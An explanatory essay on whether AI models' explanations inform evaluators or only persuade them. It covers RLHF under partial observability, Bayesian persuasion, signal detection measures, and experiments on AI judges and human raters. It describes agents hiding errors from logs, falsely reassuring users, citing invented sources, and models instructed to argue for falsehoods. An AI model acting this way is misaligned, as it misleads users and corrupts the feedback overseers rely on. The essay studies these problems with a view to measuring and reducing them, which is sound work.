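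Developers can also correct the training instead of improving the logs. If they know what the evaluator believes on seeing each log, they can build those beliefs into the training and work back from G_obs to G. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated evaluator in four small cases. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four, and the corrected version found it in three, including both NumPy cases. In those two, it chose default logging despite the evaluator's underestimation. The corrected version failed in one of the two CUDA cases because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the ratings cannot be used to separate the values of those two outcomes. Lang and colleagues attribute its success in the other CUDA case to luck.

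The method needs a full description of the evaluator's beliefs, which developers don't have for real people. Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes in the description lead to only small mistakes in the inferred return, provided that a correct description would have determined the return.

Li and colleagues instead add a monitor that sees the agent's full history and reports deception, and a verifier that checks the monitor's reports. A confirmed report lowers the agent's reward. They prove that with a perfect verifier and a large enough penalty, the agent's best response is never deceptive. But this would not deter verbose logging, because there is no deception to report and the agent keeps the higher rating without a penalty.

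### How far the model applies to explanations

In Lang and colleagues' model, which was not written about explanations, what the evaluator sees depends on the state of the world and not directly on what the agent says. A log can omit details or include many, but it cannot show an installation that never took place. They mention an AI system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures them that the assets are growing, but they leave that problem out of the analysis. The invented handbook and the three imaginary specialists are examples of the same problem. The model therefore works well for evidence that is selective or takes effort to produce, but it leaves out the easiest way to raise a rating, which is to write something false.

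It also treats the evaluator as someone who cannot see everything, whereas the mathematician with twenty minutes sees every line of the proof but can't work out what follows from it. Emmons told Filan that he also had this kind of limit in mind. If a chess program examines ten times as many positions as a person does, it has, in a sense, access to a fact that the person can't observe. He added that the paper contains nothing precise about limited reasoning. It seems reasonable to apply the two errors and the four ways of changing them to limited reasoning, since they require only a deserved rating and an actual one. The theorem also assumes, among other things, that the evaluator rates by averaging over possible histories.

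*RLHS* (2025) makes a different criticism, that the model counts only value within the interaction and leaves out what the user does next. For example, someone who wrongly believes that CUDA is installed may promise a colleague results by the evening. In the model, the false belief affects the rating but has no later consequences, so the model probably understates the harm of overestimation.

### A truthful report that leaves accuracy unchanged

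In the CUDA and NumPy examples, the evaluator is wrong about what the agent does. Lang and colleagues show that if the evaluator knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, average G_obs would equal average G, and maximizing one would maximize the other. They call this case unrealistic. The result also depends on ratings being a matter of degree. With yes-or-no verdicts, even a fully rational evaluator who knows exactly what the other side is doing can be persuaded.

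The economics paper *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor and a judge. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He chooses how to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full outcome honestly.

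The same arithmetic applies to a model and an evaluator. Suppose that 30 of every 100 programs a model writes are correct, and that the evaluator accepts a program if it is at least as likely to be correct as wrong. Without more information, the evaluator rejects them all. Now the model supplies a test with each program and truthfully reports whether the program passed. Every correct program passes, but the test is lenient enough that 30 of the 70 wrong ones pass too. The evaluator knows all of this. A program that passes is equally likely to be correct or wrong, so the evaluator accepts it.

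| What the evaluator receives | Accepted | False acceptances | False rejections | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Honest report of the lenient test | 60 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Honest report of a perfect test | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Acceptance rises from 0 to 60%, but accuracy stays at 70% because the report replaces thirty false rejections with thirty false acceptances. The report contains information, since the evaluator now knows for certain that the forty programs that failed are wrong, but the evaluator would have rejected those anyway. A perfect test would make every verdict right, but the model would get only half as many acceptances.

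Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other investigation does better for the prosecutor. If any more wrong programs passed, a program that passed would be more likely wrong than right, and the evaluator would reject everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that, in general, under the design that is best for the persuader, a receiver who takes the action the persuader likes least is certain that it is right, and a receiver with any doubt is only just persuaded.

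The lenient test does well on the technique test because it gets all the correct programs accepted and fewer than half of the wrong ones. Accuracy still doesn't improve, because there are so many more wrong programs than correct ones. In the language of proof systems, the lenient test is complete, since it passes every correct program, but not sound, since it also passes some wrong ones. A developer who wants to know whether a way of explaining helps evaluators therefore has to count how many correct and wrong answers it will accompany.

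The model's gain from a lenient test depends on the yes-or-no verdict. Suppose the developer instead rewarded the model with the evaluator's stated probability that the program is correct. With the lenient test, the evaluator says 50% for sixty programs and 0% for forty, which averages 30%. The average is also 30% with a perfect test or with no report. The model would gain nothing from designing either a lenient test or a good one. This holds only if the evaluator knows how the test works and draws the right conclusion from it. If the evaluator overrates the test, a lenient design increases the model's reward under either scheme.

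### Evidence that a sceptical evaluator can check

Unlike the prosecutor, an AI model can often suppress unfavorable results, for instance by running ten tests and mentioning only the three that its program passed. In slides on a communication experiment, Frechette (2017) sorts the standard economic models by whether the receiver can verify messages and whether the sender commits to a way of reporting before learning the facts. Bayesian persuasion has full commitment and unverifiable messages. Cheap talk has neither commitment nor verification. Disclosure has verifiable messages without commitment, so the sender can't lie but can withhold information.

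Many of the doubtful statements in the earlier cases, such as the assurance that there is no doubt about 24, are cheap talk. A rational evaluator should ignore them if they know that the model's objective is approval whether or not its answer is correct. The count of the factors of 5 in 100! is closer to disclosure, since the evaluator can check each step.

A suspicious evaluator can do surprisingly well when evidence is verifiable, as Paul Milgrom and John Roberts argue in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). Suppose there are ten standard tests for a program, and the evaluator knows what they are and can rerun any of them. The model knows all the results and chooses which to show. If the evaluator assumes that the missing results are about average, the model will hide every failure and the program will look better than it is. If the evaluator instead counts each missing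 result as a failure, a program that passes eight tests gets full credit only if the model shows all eight passes, and hiding the two failures gains nothing. The evaluator then reaches the right count, even though the model cares only about approval and the evaluator has rerun only the tests the model chose to show.

The economist Rappoport describes criminal trials, financial audits and investment pitches in this way. What people say in these settings can often be verified, so the concern is more that they will omit evidence than that they will misrepresent it. Any rational observer is sceptical of what an interested party presents.

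This works only if the evaluator knows what evidence could exist. The resident who asked about the main street had no list of studies, and so no reason to notice that three were missing. The model must also have the evidence to show. If a program is correct but three of the ten tests won't run on it, an evaluator who assumes the worst will underrate it and may reject it.

Milgrom and Roberts also assume that showing evidence has no drawbacks. The NumPy example shows what happens when it does. The evaluator who gives a silent log only a 10% chance of meaning success is close to the sceptic in the disclosure argument, and this scepticism makes the agent produce the verbose log. Emmons accepted Filan's suggestion that overjustification is partly a drawback of being cautious about what an AI system does. He also called the incentive to inform a force for good in RLHF because it works against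 the incentive to deceive.

In that example, the sceptical evaluator does better than the trusting one despite the tax. The best available policy is worth 2 points, and the sceptical evaluator gets one worth 1.5, while the trusting evaluator gets one worth 0. Scepticism would do worse than trust only if the evaluator disliked the long log so much that they would rather not have NumPy at all.

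## How to measure whether explanations inform or only persuade

The formal models take the true value of every answer as given. A developer working with real evaluators has to establish that value separately, at least for a sample of questions, and can then count the evaluators' errors with and without explanations.

The basic experiment needs both correct and wrong answers, sorted by a standard more reliable than the evaluators being tested. Some evaluators see an answer alone, and others see the same answer with an explanation. Because the answer stays the same, any systematic difference between the verdicts comes from the explanation. People remember answers they have already judged, so each person should see only one version of each answer. An AI judge can judge both versions if it doesn't retain its first verdict.

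*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges this way on questions about images. Its two controls were vague text that would fit any answer and an explanation written for a different question. If either raises acceptance as much as a real explanation does, the evaluators are responding to the mere presence of text.

The experiment measures H, the share of correct answers that evaluators accept, and F, the share of wrong answers that they accept. An explanation that raises H and lowers F clearly informs. Often, though, both rates rise, and it isn't obvious whether the explanation informs evaluators or only persuades them.

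### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

Psychologists handle this problem with signal detection theory, which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. They give the example of hypnosis, under which people sometimes remember more but also report more false memories. Hypnosis may improve people's memory, or it may just make them more willing to report things they are unsure of.

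Here, the theory assumes that each answer convinces the evaluator to some degree, and that the evaluator accepts the answer if that degree is above a threshold. Correct answers are more convincing on average, but some look doubtful and some wrong ones look good, so the two groups overlap. If the evaluator lowers the threshold, they accept more correct answers but also more wrong ones. The only way to accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones is to reduce the overlap.

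Two formulas separate these changes:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

For a rate p, z(p) is the point on the normal (bell-shaped) curve with a share p of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Discrimination, d′, is 0 if the evaluator can't tell correct answers from wrong ones, and 2 if correct answers are on average two standard deviations more convincing than wrong ones. The acceptance threshold, c, is 0 if the evaluator favours neither verdict, and negative if the evaluator leans towards accepting.

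Suppose that without explanations, evaluators accept 60% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. We then try two styles of explanation.

| | H | F | d′ | c | Accuracy if 50% of answers are correct | Accuracy if 90% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| Explanation A | 80% | 25% | 1.52 | −0.08 | 77.5% | 79.5% |
| Explanation B | 80% | 63% | 0.51 | −0.59 | 58.5% | 75.7% |

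Evaluators accept correct answers equally often with either style. Explanation A also helps them reject wrong answers, and d′ triples. Explanation B doesn't change d′ but lowers the threshold. Evaluators could have produced B's figures without reading any explanation, by being less strict. H and F are the same whether evaluators lowered their standards or B made every answer seem more convincing by the same amount, so these figures can't distinguish the two.

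*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports cases of explanations that inform and explanations that only persuade. With two of the explanation styles it tested, users accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Only explanations that argued both for and against the answer led users to accept more correct answers and reject more wrong ones than when they saw the solution alone.

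These formulas assume that both groups of answers follow normal curves with the same spread. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, d′ is independent of the threshold only if this holds, and they consider the equal spread particularly doubtful. If the spreads differ, d′ can change even when only the threshold has moved.

Yes-or-no verdicts cannot reveal this, so it is better to ask evaluators how confident they are. Wen and colleagues let people choose 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Each boundary between two levels works as a threshold, so five levels give four pairs of H and F. Plotting H against F gives the ROC curve, and the area under it measures discrimination whatever the threshold. The area is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgment.

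Telling evaluators to be careful can also shift the threshold alone. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), which tested ways to make language models less susceptible to misinformation, three interventions on one model moved the threshold c by about 0.3 but changed the ROC area by less than 0.005.

### Why accuracy misleads when most answers are correct

In our example, accuracy reveals the problem with explanation B if half the answers are correct. It rises from 60% to 77.5% with explanation A but falls to 58.5% with B. If 90% of the answers are correct, however, B also raises accuracy, to about 76%. Evaluators can't tell correct answers from wrong ones any better than before, and they now accept 63% of the wrong ones instead of 40%. Accuracy rises because the gain on the many correct answers outweighs the loss on the few wrong ones. With these rates, B improves accuracy whenever more than about 53.5%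 of answers are correct.

So evaluators can be highly accurate on a mostly correct policy even if its explanations only persuade them. An evaluator who approved every answer without reading it would be 90% accurate, more accurate than the evaluators who read explanation A.

B corrects more verdicts than it makes wrong here, just as a friendly tone can when an evaluator is too suspicious. But the developer could have made evaluators more lenient by telling them how often the policy is right, without training the policy to use a style that also makes wrong answers more convincing. The benefit would also disappear on harder questions, where more of the answers are wrong.

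B is also bad for training because it reduces J, the gap between the average rewards for correct and wrong answers (H − F), from 0.20 to 0.17, while A raises it to 0.55. Yet a developer who looks only at approval would choose B, since evaluators approve 78% of all answers with B and 74.5% with A.

Cai and colleagues recommend reporting results for correct and wrong answers separately for this reason. The AI judges they tested lost less than two points of accuracy on average, but their rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 13 points. They also advise against a measure that looks more specific, the share of correct rejections that an explanation overturns. A judge who rejects 80 wrong answers and then reverses 40 of those rejections scores 50%, the same as one who rejects 4 and reverses 2, although the first does twenty times as much harm.

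A mostly correct policy also makes F hard to estimate. A sample of 100 answers would contain only about ten wrong ones, and the standard error on a rate of 63% would then be about 15 percentage points. A developer therefore has to find or write more wrong answers. Cai and colleagues had a model write plausible wrong answers to 70 easy questions, which rarely produce natural errors. They analysed these answers separately from the main set. This was sensible because deliberate errors may be easier or harder to spot than accidental ones.

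### What a single verdict cannot show

Suppose an evaluator is about to reject 24, the correct number of zeros at the end of 100!, but accepts it after reading an explanation. This happens equally often with explanations A and B, because both raise acceptance of correct answers to 80%. They differ in how likely the evaluator would have been to accept 25 if the model had argued for it. You can't learn that from one rating, so you can't tell from the rating which kind of explanation the evaluator read. A developer who reads the explanation may find other evidence, such as a citation to a handbook that doesn't exist.

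A single acceptance doesn't show that the explanation made a difference, since evaluators accept 60% of correct answers without one. Researchers can test for a difference by asking for a verdict before and after the evaluator sees the explanation. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) bases two measures on this approach. A person decides alone, sees the AI's advice and decides again. The measures leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because in those cases nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI.

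- Relative AI reliance: among cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: among cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Relative AI reliance is like H and relative self-reliance is like 1 − F, but both count only cases where the advice differed from the person's initial answer. Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They chose reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. One group saw only the AI's verdict, and the other also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it.

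| | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 29.6% | 71.9% |
| Verdict with highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% |

The rise in AI reliance was on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05), and the fall in self-reliance was not significant. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the explanations reduced under-reliance without simply making people follow the AI more. They also take the 72% self-reliance without explanations as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice. But those people switched to correct advice only slightly more often than to wrong advice (30% versus 28%), which suggests that they were mostly just reluctant to switch. With explanations, people switched to correct advice 39% of the time and to wrong advice 31% of the time, which suggests that they could tell the two apart somewhat better but were also more willing to switch in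 general.

Reporting only one of the measures can make a mixed result look good. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that used examples increased relative AI reliance compared with explanations that listed features, but reduced relative self-reliance compared with no explanation.

A single combined score has the same problem as accuracy. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on whether people followed the AI did not differ measurably between correct and wrong advice. According to the paper, these results do not establish that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

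Researchers have not settled on a common measure. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies, of which 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 10 reported relative AI reliance, and 9 reported relative self-reliance. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, which is informative only if we know when the AI was right. Many also asked people how much they trusted the system, but people can trust a system highly just because it agrees with them. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a statistical foundation. They propose separating how often a person follows the AI from how well the person can tell when to follow it.

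### Testing one feature, before and after training

A developer can run the technique test on a single feature, such as a confident tone, by adding it to wrong answers and changing nothing else. If evaluators then accept more of those answers, the feature can make wrong answers more persuasive. Cai and colleagues did this with a red box drawn around the object that the answer named. The box showed judges where to look but gave no evidence that the answer was correct, and they rejected fewer wrong answers when they saw it.

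The developer should also add the feature to correct answers. A feature that raises acceptance of wrong answers by two points and of correct ones by thirty is probably worth keeping. Studies of debate make a similar comparison by measuring how much more persuasive a model is when it argues for the correct answer than for a wrong one.

Some features of an explanation are easier to transfer to a wrong answer than others. The sentence "there is no doubt about it" fits any answer, but a step-by-step count of the factors of 5 in 100! leads to 24, so it can't be reused to support 25. For a fair test, a model has to write the most convincing count it can for the wrong answer.

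The result applies only to the policy that wrote the explanations. An F of 25% for explanation A describes that policy's current wrong answers and the arguments it makes for them. Training on approval favours arguments whose flaws evaluators miss, so F may rise even if the layout looks the same. The developer therefore has to repeat the test on the trained policy's answers.

Wen and colleagues did this with evaluators who didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. They compared false acceptance rates only on questions both versions got wrong. Without this restriction, the rate could have risen even if the model had become no more persuasive, because training might have removed the obvious mistakes and left the subtle ones.

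The reading questions had only two options, so when both versions were wrong, they chose the same option and differed only in their arguments. The programming task doesn't allow such a clean comparison, because the evaluator judges the program itself, and two wrong programs can contain different bugs.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found in *Human-AI Complementarity* that AI assistance helped people check facts at first but stopped helping once they had more practice. A good result with new evaluators may therefore not hold for the same people months later.

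### What can stand in for full information

All these measures require someone to know which answers are correct. Nobody can observe how an evaluator would judge if fully informed, so researchers use substitutes, each of which misses some errors.

Expert panels without a time limit come closest to the original idea. For the reading questions that Wen and colleagues used, three to five people chose the correct answer with no time limit. Jain and colleagues had high-quality raters label 1,918 sentences as accurate or inaccurate.

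The members of a panel can all make the same mistake, as the mathematicians who rejected Heegner's proof did. Explanations that mislead ordinary evaluators can also mislead a panel. A panel should therefore reach its verdict before it sees the policy's argument. Otherwise, the argument may influence the verdict that is used as the standard.

Even small errors in the reference answers can make good explanations look less useful than they are. When Cai and colleagues had four people check a sample of their reference answers, a majority judged 93% of them correct. If 7% of the labels in each group were wrong, the d′ of 1.52 for explanation A would fall to about 1.27.

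Unit tests, which run a program on set inputs and check the outputs, take less work to apply, and rhetoric doesn't affect their results. In the programming benchmark that Wen and colleagues used, each problem has 34 tests on average, and a program counts as correct only if it passes all of them. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Some wrong programs passed all of the evaluators' tests, so using those tests as the standard would have counted those programs as correct. A larger set of tests misses fewer errors, but a program can still fail on an input that nobody thought to include. Tests also usually don't measure how easy the code is to read or maintain.

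Machine-checked proofs, such as the November 2026 Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, leave the least room for error. A proof checker confirms that a formal statement follows from its axioms, but people still have to make sure that the statement matches the original question. The checker also doesn't verify the explanation written for people, which may contain a gap or an invented source even though the theorem is true.

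### Judging after the outcome

For practical advice, the best evidence is often what happens to the person who follows it. Someone who rates a shopping assistant straight after a conversation has to predict whether a recommended television will suit them, and the assistant has just influenced that prediction. *RLHS* calls the value they expect at this point the foresight value. It proposes training on hindsight instead, by collecting the rating after the evaluator has learned the outcome.

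Waiting for real outcomes is slow and could expose people to harm, so the method simulates them. A language model predicts what the user would do after the conversation and how it would turn out, and the evaluator sees this prediction before giving a rating. The simulated outcome depends on what the user bought, not on how the assistant described it, so the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes. An inaccurate simulator need not bring this incentive back, although an assistant might still learn to steer users towards products that the simulator overrates.

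*RLHS* tested two trained assistants on 200 people in a shopping task. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant about features they couldn't see. They decided whether to buy, rated the assistant, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the assistant again. Their true utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable item. For a suitable item, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price they paid.

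| Assistant trained on | Rating before the outcome (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two assistants received almost equal immediate ratings, though one left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. The immediate ratings correlated significantly with true utility only for the other assistant, which was trained on hindsight.

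Even with hindsight, the second rating could expose bad purchases but not missed ones, because people who bought nothing received no further information. A shopper whom the assistant had wrongly talked out of a suitable television never found out. Real outcomes usually have the same gap, because people don't see what would have happened if they had chosen differently. A town that closes its main street, for example, can't count the customers who would have come if the street had stayed open.

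Luck also affects outcomes, so they don't always match the quality of the advice. And a good outcome can hide a bad explanation. A shopper who is happy with a television has no reason to check whether the review the assistant cited exists.

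## Experiments that keep the answer fixed and change the explanation

Cai and colleagues ran the basic experiment on AI judges with a benchmark they built and named JUPE. Its main set has 180 questions about images such as medical scans and charts. A small model, GPT-5.4 mini, answered them all and got 84 right and 96 wrong. Fourteen image-reading models then judged each answer against the image, without seeing the correct answer. They judged the same answers repeatedly, and only the explanation changed:

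- No explanation.
- Reasoning trace: what GPT-5.4 mini wrote while working out the answer.
- Plain justification: 80 to 100 words on why this is the answer. The instructions told the writer not to invent visual details.
- Deliberate persuasion: the reasoning trace rewritten with one of 41 techniques, such as compliments, threats or expert endorsement.
- Vacuous control: general remarks about examining the image carefully, which would fit any question.
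- Mismatched control: a reasoning trace from a different question in the same field.

| Explanation | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 57.6% | 19.1 points |
| Reasoning trace | 88.3% | 71.4% | 16.9 |
| Plain justification | 87.4% | 70.3% | 17.1 |
| Deliberate persuasion | 87.4% | 70.1% | 17.3 |
| Vacuous | 74.9% | 54.5% | 20.4 |
| Mismatched | 46.0% | 25.5% | 20.5 |

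With any of the three supportive explanations, judges' rejection rate fell by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points for wrong answers and by about 11 points for correct ones. The acceptance threshold, c, fell by 0.39 to 0.45 on average. Discrimination, d′, rose by less than 0.1, and the confidence intervals include zero. Cai and colleagues call this effect "plausibility capture", in which coherent text supporting an answer lowers the judge's threshold for accepting it. Most of this shift does not show up in accuracy, which fell only from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%.

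Discrimination may have changed even though no clear change was found. Without explanations, the judges' average d′, calculated from their rates, is only about 0.6. For plain justifications, the confidence interval on the change runs from −0.16 to +0.26, so either a useful improvement or a loss is still possible.

Supportive explanations changed judges' confident verdicts as well as their close calls. When a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", a supportive explanation led it to accept the same answer 36% to 39% of the time, compared with 10% for vacuous text.

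GPT-5.4 mini was trying to answer the questions when it wrote the reasoning traces, and it got 96 of them wrong. Its reasoning on those questions contained honest mistakes, like the one about 100!, and led to at least as many false acceptances as deliberate persuasion did. A clear layout can help an evaluator find a false step, but only if the evaluator checks the steps and can recognize the error. On average, these judges gained little or nothing from having the reasoning laid out.

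### What the controls and the exceptions add

Attaching text to an answer did not by itself make judges more likely to accept it. Vacuous explanations made judges slightly stricter, and mismatched ones made them much stricter, leading them to reject 54% of the correct answers. So the judges read the explanations, and an explanation had to support the particular answer to make them more likely to accept it. The mismatched control also shows induced error in the other direction, since an irrelevant explanation led judges to reject correct answers they would have accepted without it.

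Two of the fourteen judges rejected more wrong answers when shown supportive explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly stricter, but by about the same amount with vacuous text as with real support, so the content seems to have made little difference. GPT-5.6 Luna improved, with d′ rising by 0.22 to 0.50 depending on the kind of explanation. But its d′ also rose by 0.29 with vacuous text, so the explanations' content may not account for much of the gain. On a second set of images, Luna accepted wrong answers 4 to 6 points more often with explanations than without.

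Twelve of the judges took part with that second set, in which half the answers are correct and half are wrong. Their accuracy fell from about 80% without explanations to 77% with plain justifications, and to 73% when a red box also marked the object named in the answer.

Being able to answer the question only partly protected judges from accepting a wrong answer. The judges could correctly answer 93% of the 70 easy questions that were paired with deliberately wrong answers. They rejected 84% of those wrong answers without an explanation and 77% with a persuasive one. Because this set contains no correct answers, it can't show whether the explanations changed the judges' ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones or only their threshold for accepting an answer.

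### Rhetoric and warnings

The 41 persuasion techniques were no more effective on average than a plain justification. Three models rated how much rhetoric each technique added, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the ratings had no correlation with how many extra wrong answers judges accepted. Threats, the most rhetorical technique, reduced rejection of wrong answers by 15.2 points, compared with 14.4 for the least rhetorical technique, which adds a lot of information.

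This doesn't show that rhetoric is harmless. No technique averaged more than 3 out of 5, and the instructions required every rewrite to keep the original evidence, so the explanations differed much more in style than in evidence. But a developer who screens training data for pushy language would miss most of the effect that Cai and colleagues measured.

They also tried adding one sentence to the judge's instructions, using ten of the judges and persuasive explanations. Warning that the explanation might bias the judge, or that it might be persuasive, did almost nothing on average, and neither did asking the judge to summarize it first. Two instructions helped somewhat:

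| Instruction | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation shown | 40.2% | 22.5% |
| Explanation, no extra instruction | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Explanation, be conservative in accepting | 30.4% | 14.3% |
| Explanation, work out your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |

Both instructions also made the judges reject more correct answers. The average rates give a d′ of about 0.52 with no extra instruction, 0.55 with the conservative one and 0.51 with the instruction to answer first, so the instructions mostly undid part of the change in the threshold. The conservative instruction nearly doubled one judge's rejection rate for wrong answers, from 26% to 49%, but slightly reduced another's.

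### When detailed explanations make evaluators stricter

Explanations can also raise the threshold. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five language models check restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements. The models saw short customer reviews, which always included one that exposed the error if the recommendation was wrong. Each recommendation came either with no account of how the assistant had reached it or with one of three increasingly detailed accounts. In the most detailed account, the assistant claimed to have rechecked the requirement that a wrong recommendation violated.

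The judges caught at least 99% of the wrong recommendations whichever account they saw. But as the accounts became more detailed, the share of correct recommendations the judges rejected rose from 39% to 60%, and their accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. Qwen3-Next-80B's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%, while two Claude Opus models changed little.

Some of the false rejections came from how the reviews were displayed. In about 60% of them, the judge wrote that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Labelling each review with its restaurant eliminated that complaint and greatly reduced false rejections, but in three of the five models the number still rose with the level of detail. Some judges treated a requirement as unmet when no review confirmed it.

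Chen and colleagues attribute the change to the threshold, because d′ stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. That estimate is fragile because, without an account, the judges missed only about four of 285 errors, so stricter judging could catch almost no more. The experiment can't show whether a detailed account would help or hurt judges when errors are hard to spot.

The two experiments may disagree because JUPE's explanations mostly describe what is in the image, whereas the restaurant accounts mostly assert that somebody checked. JUPE's vacuous text also mentions careful examination without giving any evidence, and it too made judges slightly stricter. Neither team tested this idea directly.

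### Length, confidence and human evaluators

An explanation's length can sway people. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. Most of the questions were hard enough that people had to rely on the model's response. In one experiment, the explanation was long, short or missing, and the response was worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure.

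Long explanations made people more confident in the answer than short ones, and short ones more than none. But people were no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of confidence. The data were about four times as likely if these two conditions did not differ as if they did. Length therefore shifted people's threshold for accepting an answer, at least for readers who could not check the content.

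The statements of confidence worked differently. People trusted an answer less when the explanation expressed uncertainty, which is sensible if the model's uncertainty tracks its accuracy. It did. The models' internal probabilities separated correct answers from wrong ones with an area under the curve of about 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read the models' normal explanations managed about 0.6. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgments in which the stated confidence matched the internal probability, people's discrimination improved for all three models tested. This supports the earlier point that a confident tone can be informative when the model's record backs it up. However, the researchers selected the matching cases afterwards, so nobody in the experiment had used a model whose stated confidence always matched its internal probability.

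More persuasive wording doesn't seem to help people decide either. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 320 people predicted things such as whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw an AI prediction, and some also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The researchers expected persuasion to reduce accuracy, but found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. People with explanations followed the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, which looks like a lower threshold for accepting its predictions. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive explanations may have made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

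The figures in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* are harder to read. Each of its five groups had 25 people, who judged four correct and four wrong answers to difficult science and maths problems. The paper concludes that reasoning traces persuade without informing, and that only arguments for and against an answer improve discrimination. Its published rates don't separate the two so neatly:

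| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 0.19 |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 0.58 |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 0.46 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.54 |

The last two columns are calculated from the accuracy and recall in the paper. Measured by d′, the reasoning trace improved discrimination as much as the two-sided explanation did, although it didn't reduce false acceptances. But the groups are too small to confirm that the trace helped. Its d′ differs from that of the answer alone by only about one and a half standard errors, even if we treat each person's eight judgments as independent.

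### Arguing for the truth and for falsehoods

In the studies discussed so far, most wrong answers were a model's own mistakes. Other researchers have instructed models to argue for falsehoods, which shows how much an explanation can sway people when it is written to mislead them.

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 1,192 people to rate how true news headlines and trivia statements were, from 1 to 5. Participants then received feedback from an AI system and could revise their rating. Half of the feedback was deceptive. Some people saw only the label "true" or "false", and others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3.

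A deceptive label without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the label lowered belief by 1.72 points and the explanation lowered it by a further 0.72. Because one group saw only the label, the additional change comes from the explanation and not from learning whether the AI called the headline true or false. People resisted somewhat more when the explanation of a false headline didn't logically support its conclusion, which suggests that they paid some attention to the argument.

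Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did. This may be because people's first ratings already leaned towards the truth, leaving honest explanations less room to move them, rather than because lies are more convincing. The paper reports neither d′ nor a threshold, so we can't tell how much the honest explanations improved discrimination.

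Whether an explanation counts as deceptive depends on the reference answer, and one of the trivia examples has the wrong one. The paper lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and classifies an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange, so anyone persuaded by that explanation ended up with the right answer. This mistake doesn't affect the results above, which are for headlines.

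A quiz experiment compares gains and losses more cleanly. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to ten two-option questions. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid to be convincing. The persuader argued for the correct answer on some questions and the wrong one on others.

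| | Accuracy when the persuader argues for the correct answer | Accuracy when the persuader argues for the wrong answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone (no persuader) | – | – | 70.2% |
| Human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |

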